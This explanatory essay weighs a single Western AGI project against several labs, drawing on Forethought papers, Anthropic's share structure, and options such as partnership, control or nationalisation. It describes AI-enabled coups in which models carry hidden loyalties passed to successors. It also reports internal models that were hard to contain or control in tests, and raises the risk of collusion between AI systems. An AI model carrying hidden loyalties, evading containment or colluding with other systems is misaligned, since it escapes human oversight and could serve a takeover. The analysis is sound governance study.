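A single leader could emerge if one company outpaced the others or if a government merged its country's labs. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines such a merger. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Many of the paper's arguments also apply to a private company that is far ahead.

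The main benefit is time, because a lab with no close rival can test a model for another six months without losing its place. In Gan's model of the race, a lone lab can't lose the prize to a rival, so it accepts a month's delay if the delay cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 per cent. The threshold is the same for three labs under a perfectly enforced common rule, but a single lab would not need antitrust lawyers to approve the delay.

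A foreign competitor would undo much of this. Suppose three American labs are racing an equally capable Chinese one. Merging the American labs leaves two racers instead of four, and the required cut in hazard falls from 10.6 to 5 per cent. This is an improvement, but 5 per cent is still twenty times the figure for a lab with no rival.

Merging the labs' computing power could give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to slow down later. Forethought doubts it reliably would. China might merge its own labs, try harder to steal American models or even blockade Taiwan. A large project could also be slow and bureaucratic. And if politicians had created it to beat China, they might find it hard to pause when a pause mattered most.

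It is also uncertain whether a leader would use its lead to improve safety. Anthropic promises in its current policy to delay if it is clearly ahead with an extremely capable model, and it held back Mythos Preview for nine weeks when few models could match it. But nine weeks is short, and the company can rewrite its policy.

The other benefit is security. If four labs each have a 10 per cent chance of having a model stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one lab loses a model is 34 per cent. A single project would be safer if its own risk stayed below 34 per cent. It could concentrate its guards and engineers in one place, probably with government help.

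A merged project would also be a more valuable target. Forethought expects that merging would do more to stop less skilled thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and would have an even stronger motive. The government could also require or provide strong security at several labs. This would cost more than protecting one, but if the government could protect three or four well enough, the security argument for a merger would mostly disappear.

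### The case against

If there is only one project, a mistake in training or a bad decision by its leaders affects everyone who depends on it. Several labs might make different mistakes. Suppose each lab has an 80 per cent chance of producing an AI system that reliably does what it should, and that the labs succeed or fail independently.

| Number of labs | At least one reliable system | At least one unreliable system |
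|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 96% | 36% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 59% |

Which column matters more depends on how much damage one bad system could do. If it could cause a catastrophe before anyone stopped it, each extra lab adds danger, and a single careful project looks better. If reliable systems could contain it, having several labs is safer. People who couldn't defeat either of two very powerful systems might still be able to decide the outcome by siding with one of them. They could also ask one system to check another's answers, with less reason to fear collusion.

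That benefit depends on the systems being truly different. Labs read the same research, train on much of the same text and sometimes distil each other's models, so their systems could share a flaw. In that case, four labs would give less protection than the table suggests.

Outsiders would also lose the ability to compare the leading lab's models with similar ones. When the government shut down Fable in June, Anthropic defended itself by showing that several other models could write the same attack code. A dominant lab could not make that defence, and regulators could not test its claims against rivals' models. Few people outside the lab would understand the technology well enough to spot misconduct.

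A sole project would also have less reason to sell its best models. Competing labs have to offer customers good products at reasonable prices. Without that pressure, a project could keep its strongest abilities for itself and leave everyone else further behind. Its founders could promise to let many companies sell access to its models, but they could withdraw that promise later because the project's survival would not depend on it.

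Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. The researchers say they are very uncertain, and that the quality of a project's design matters more than whether there is one project or several. Their conclusion also depends on their view that misaligned AI is less likely to cause a catastrophe than many of their colleagues think. Someone who puts that risk much higher could accept all their other premises and still prefer one project.

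### How a lab's leaders could seize power

Coups normally need many people, because soldiers and officials can refuse to take part. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, and describes three dangers:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state replaces soldiers or civil servants with AI systems that put that person's orders above the law.
- **Secret loyalty.** A lab's chief executive has AI researchers build hidden loyalty into the next model. That model passes the loyalty on to its successors until the military uses one of them.
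- **Exclusive access.** A few people keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan a takeover, design weapons or hack into the army's autonomous systems.

A large lead makes each of these easier. Auditors would have weaker AI than the lab they were inspecting, so they might miss a hidden loyalty. The military might also buy most of its AI from the leader, so one compromised model could reach many weapons. A plotter would not need to control all of them, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

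These dangers all require AI far more capable than the models of April 2025, when Forethought published its analysis. The first two also require armies or governments to rely heavily on that AI. Models have improved a great deal since then, but no government is known to have replaced its soldiers with autonomous systems on the scale Forethought describes.

Having several labs also means there are more chief executives who might attempt a coup. Suppose the head of any lab has a 2 per cent chance of attempting one, and an attempt from a dominant lab would succeed half the time. The overall risk from a single dominant lab is then 1 per cent. With four labs, the risk of an attempt is nearly four times as high, so competition reduces the overall risk only if rivals cut the chance of success by about three-quarters or more. They might well do so, because they would have the skill to detect a plot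 and comparable AI to resist it.

Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several independent suppliers and that no one person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The Pentagon follows the first recommendation for general-purpose models, but it has certified Palantir as the only supplier of a targeting tool. Forethought also wants government contracts to forbid help with coups. The Pentagon's phrase "any lawful use" already excludes a coup in theory, but in a constitutional crisis the person giving the orders could also be the one who judges what is lawful.

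### When a lab's own rules are the only private check

Customers cannot discipline a company by buying from someone else if nobody else has a comparable product. Employees who object can resign, but they would have to join a much weaker lab or leave the field. Rivals' restraint would not matter, because they would have no comparable model to withhold. Outside assessors like those now at Anthropic and OpenAI work by invitation, and a dominant lab would have less need to impress anyone by inviting them.

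The remaining private checks would be the company's own usage policy, its safety framework and its rules about who can dismiss its leaders. The last of these matters most, because whoever controls the board can change the other two. Anthropic has one of the most unusual arrangements, and its filing for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026 disclosed how control would work. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, a Fortune article from that month, describes the main terms.

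| Who | Power | What could end or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No end date, but amendment is possible |
| Holding company of the seven co-founders | Casts 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else | Fewer than three founders remain in it for 90 days |
| All other shareholders | Share the remaining 49.9 per cent | They can sell their shares |

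The trust is meant to have people without a financial stake choose most directors. Its trustees are not allowed to own Anthropic stock directly. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said that trustees served one-year terms and chose their own successors, and that the trust could remove the directors it had elected. The board appoints the chief executive, so the trustees could replace Dario Amodei indirectly, by electing directors willing to do it.

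The founders control Anthropic through a single share, regardless of how little of the company they own. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and doing so won't cost them any votes. If four of the seven left the holding company, the other three would keep control. Public investors will have almost no influence, which at least protects Anthropic's safety rules from shareholders who want faster growth.

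The trust's weak point is how it can be amended. Under the 2023 terms, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. If such a rule still applied and the founders' special share counted towards the majority, nobody could reach that majority without the founders. With a two-thirds threshold, the founders would need only a third of the remaining votes to weaken the body that is supposed to supervise them.

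A board's legal power may also fail in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Staff at a dominant lab would have no equally good employer to move to, so its board might find it easier to uphold a dismissal. But the directors would know that dismissing the chief executive could disrupt a service that governments and hospitals depended on.

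Neither the trustees nor the founders answer to the public. The 2023 terms allowed the company and some long-term shareholders, but not ordinary citizens, to enforce the trust. The arrangement may well produce better decisions than a normal company would, but it relies on a small group to choose good successors and resist heavy financial and political pressure.

### A lead that outsiders cannot see

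A lab can become dominant without outsiders noticing, because it uses new models internally before it sells them. Suppose two labs release equally good models on the same day. One finished its model three months ago, and the other finished nine months ago and has been improving on it since. The public would think they were level, but the second lab could be about six months ahead, or more if AI was speeding up its research.

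Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). The models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed that the companies could release the strongest ones safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

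OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Neither reply, as Axios reported it, ruled out internal-only models.

Withholding a dangerous model protects the public from people who would misuse it. It also gives the lab an advantage, since competitors cannot use or distil the model, customers cannot buy access to it and independent researchers cannot study it. If both labs did this, AI progress might appear to the public to slow down while a few thousand people used ever better systems. Outsiders would be unable to tell whether a lab was being careful or hoarding power.

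Forethought wrote in April 2025 that labs had no duty to disclose publicly what their internal models could do. California's SB 53 has since required large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public does not see them. Among outsiders, the assessors working inside Anthropic and OpenAI may now be best placed to detect a hidden lead, though both labs can redact some of what they publish.

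### Partnership, control or nationalisation

A government that could buy from only one lab would lose a lot by punishing it and gain a lot by controlling it. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Fried argues that the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic was really about this kind of dependence. Once AI becomes critical infrastructure, a supplier that can suspend it has power over the state. Fried also argues that terms such as "offensive use" require political judgement, which democracies normally leave to legislatures, courts and military authorities.

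The mildest response is a **partnership**. The lab stays private, gives officials early access to its models and sells to the government under contract. The government benefits from the lab's staff and speed without running it, and the two remain separate centres of power. But the government would depend on a company that it also had to regulate, so officials might overlook problems to keep the service running. A supplier can also restrict a service that a government has already paid for, as the Starshield dispute shows.

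**Control** would leave the lab in private hands but limit what it could do with its lead. Forethought suggests outside oversight of how the leader trains and uses its AI. The leader might also have to sell cheap access to models close to its best, and sell rivals the parameters of models trained with a tenth as much effective computation. Competitors could then start from a recent model, which would limit how far ahead the leader could get. But more companies would hold powerful models, so thieves would have more targets. Officials would also need to understand the technology well enough to check that the lab was complying.

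**Nationalisation** goes furthest. A public lab would answer to a government that voters can remove, and it would not have to earn profits or please investors. It could also use the state's security services. A congressional commission has called for an AI version of the Manhattan Project. The president might need new legislation to take over a lab, since the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing steel mills without congressional approval during the Korean War.

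A nationalised lab could also no longer refuse the state. If the government wanted to use the lab's AI for mass surveillance, only laws, courts and the consciences of public employees could stop it. Forethought fears that a single project would tie the lab closely to the president and remove one of the few organisations able to resist an abuse of power. People who worry most about an unelected executive's veto will see this as a reason to nationalise, while those who worry most about the government will see it as the main reason not to.

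A public project could keep some of the separation. In one of Forethought's designs, a central body would only train the underlying models and test their safety. It would share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers. The companies could still refuse particular uses, but the central body would decide which models they received.

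Allied countries would have little say in any of these arrangements. According to Fried, an advisory council to the French government described the June shutdown as the arrival of a long-feared "kill switch". Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers an alternative, a project that several governments would run together. One version would copy Intelsat, the international organisation set up in 1964 to run communications satellites, in which members' votes depended largely on how much they had invested. Forethought describes this model as treating AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon. Members would still have to agree in advance on whether one of them could use the system to attack another country, and on who could switch it off.
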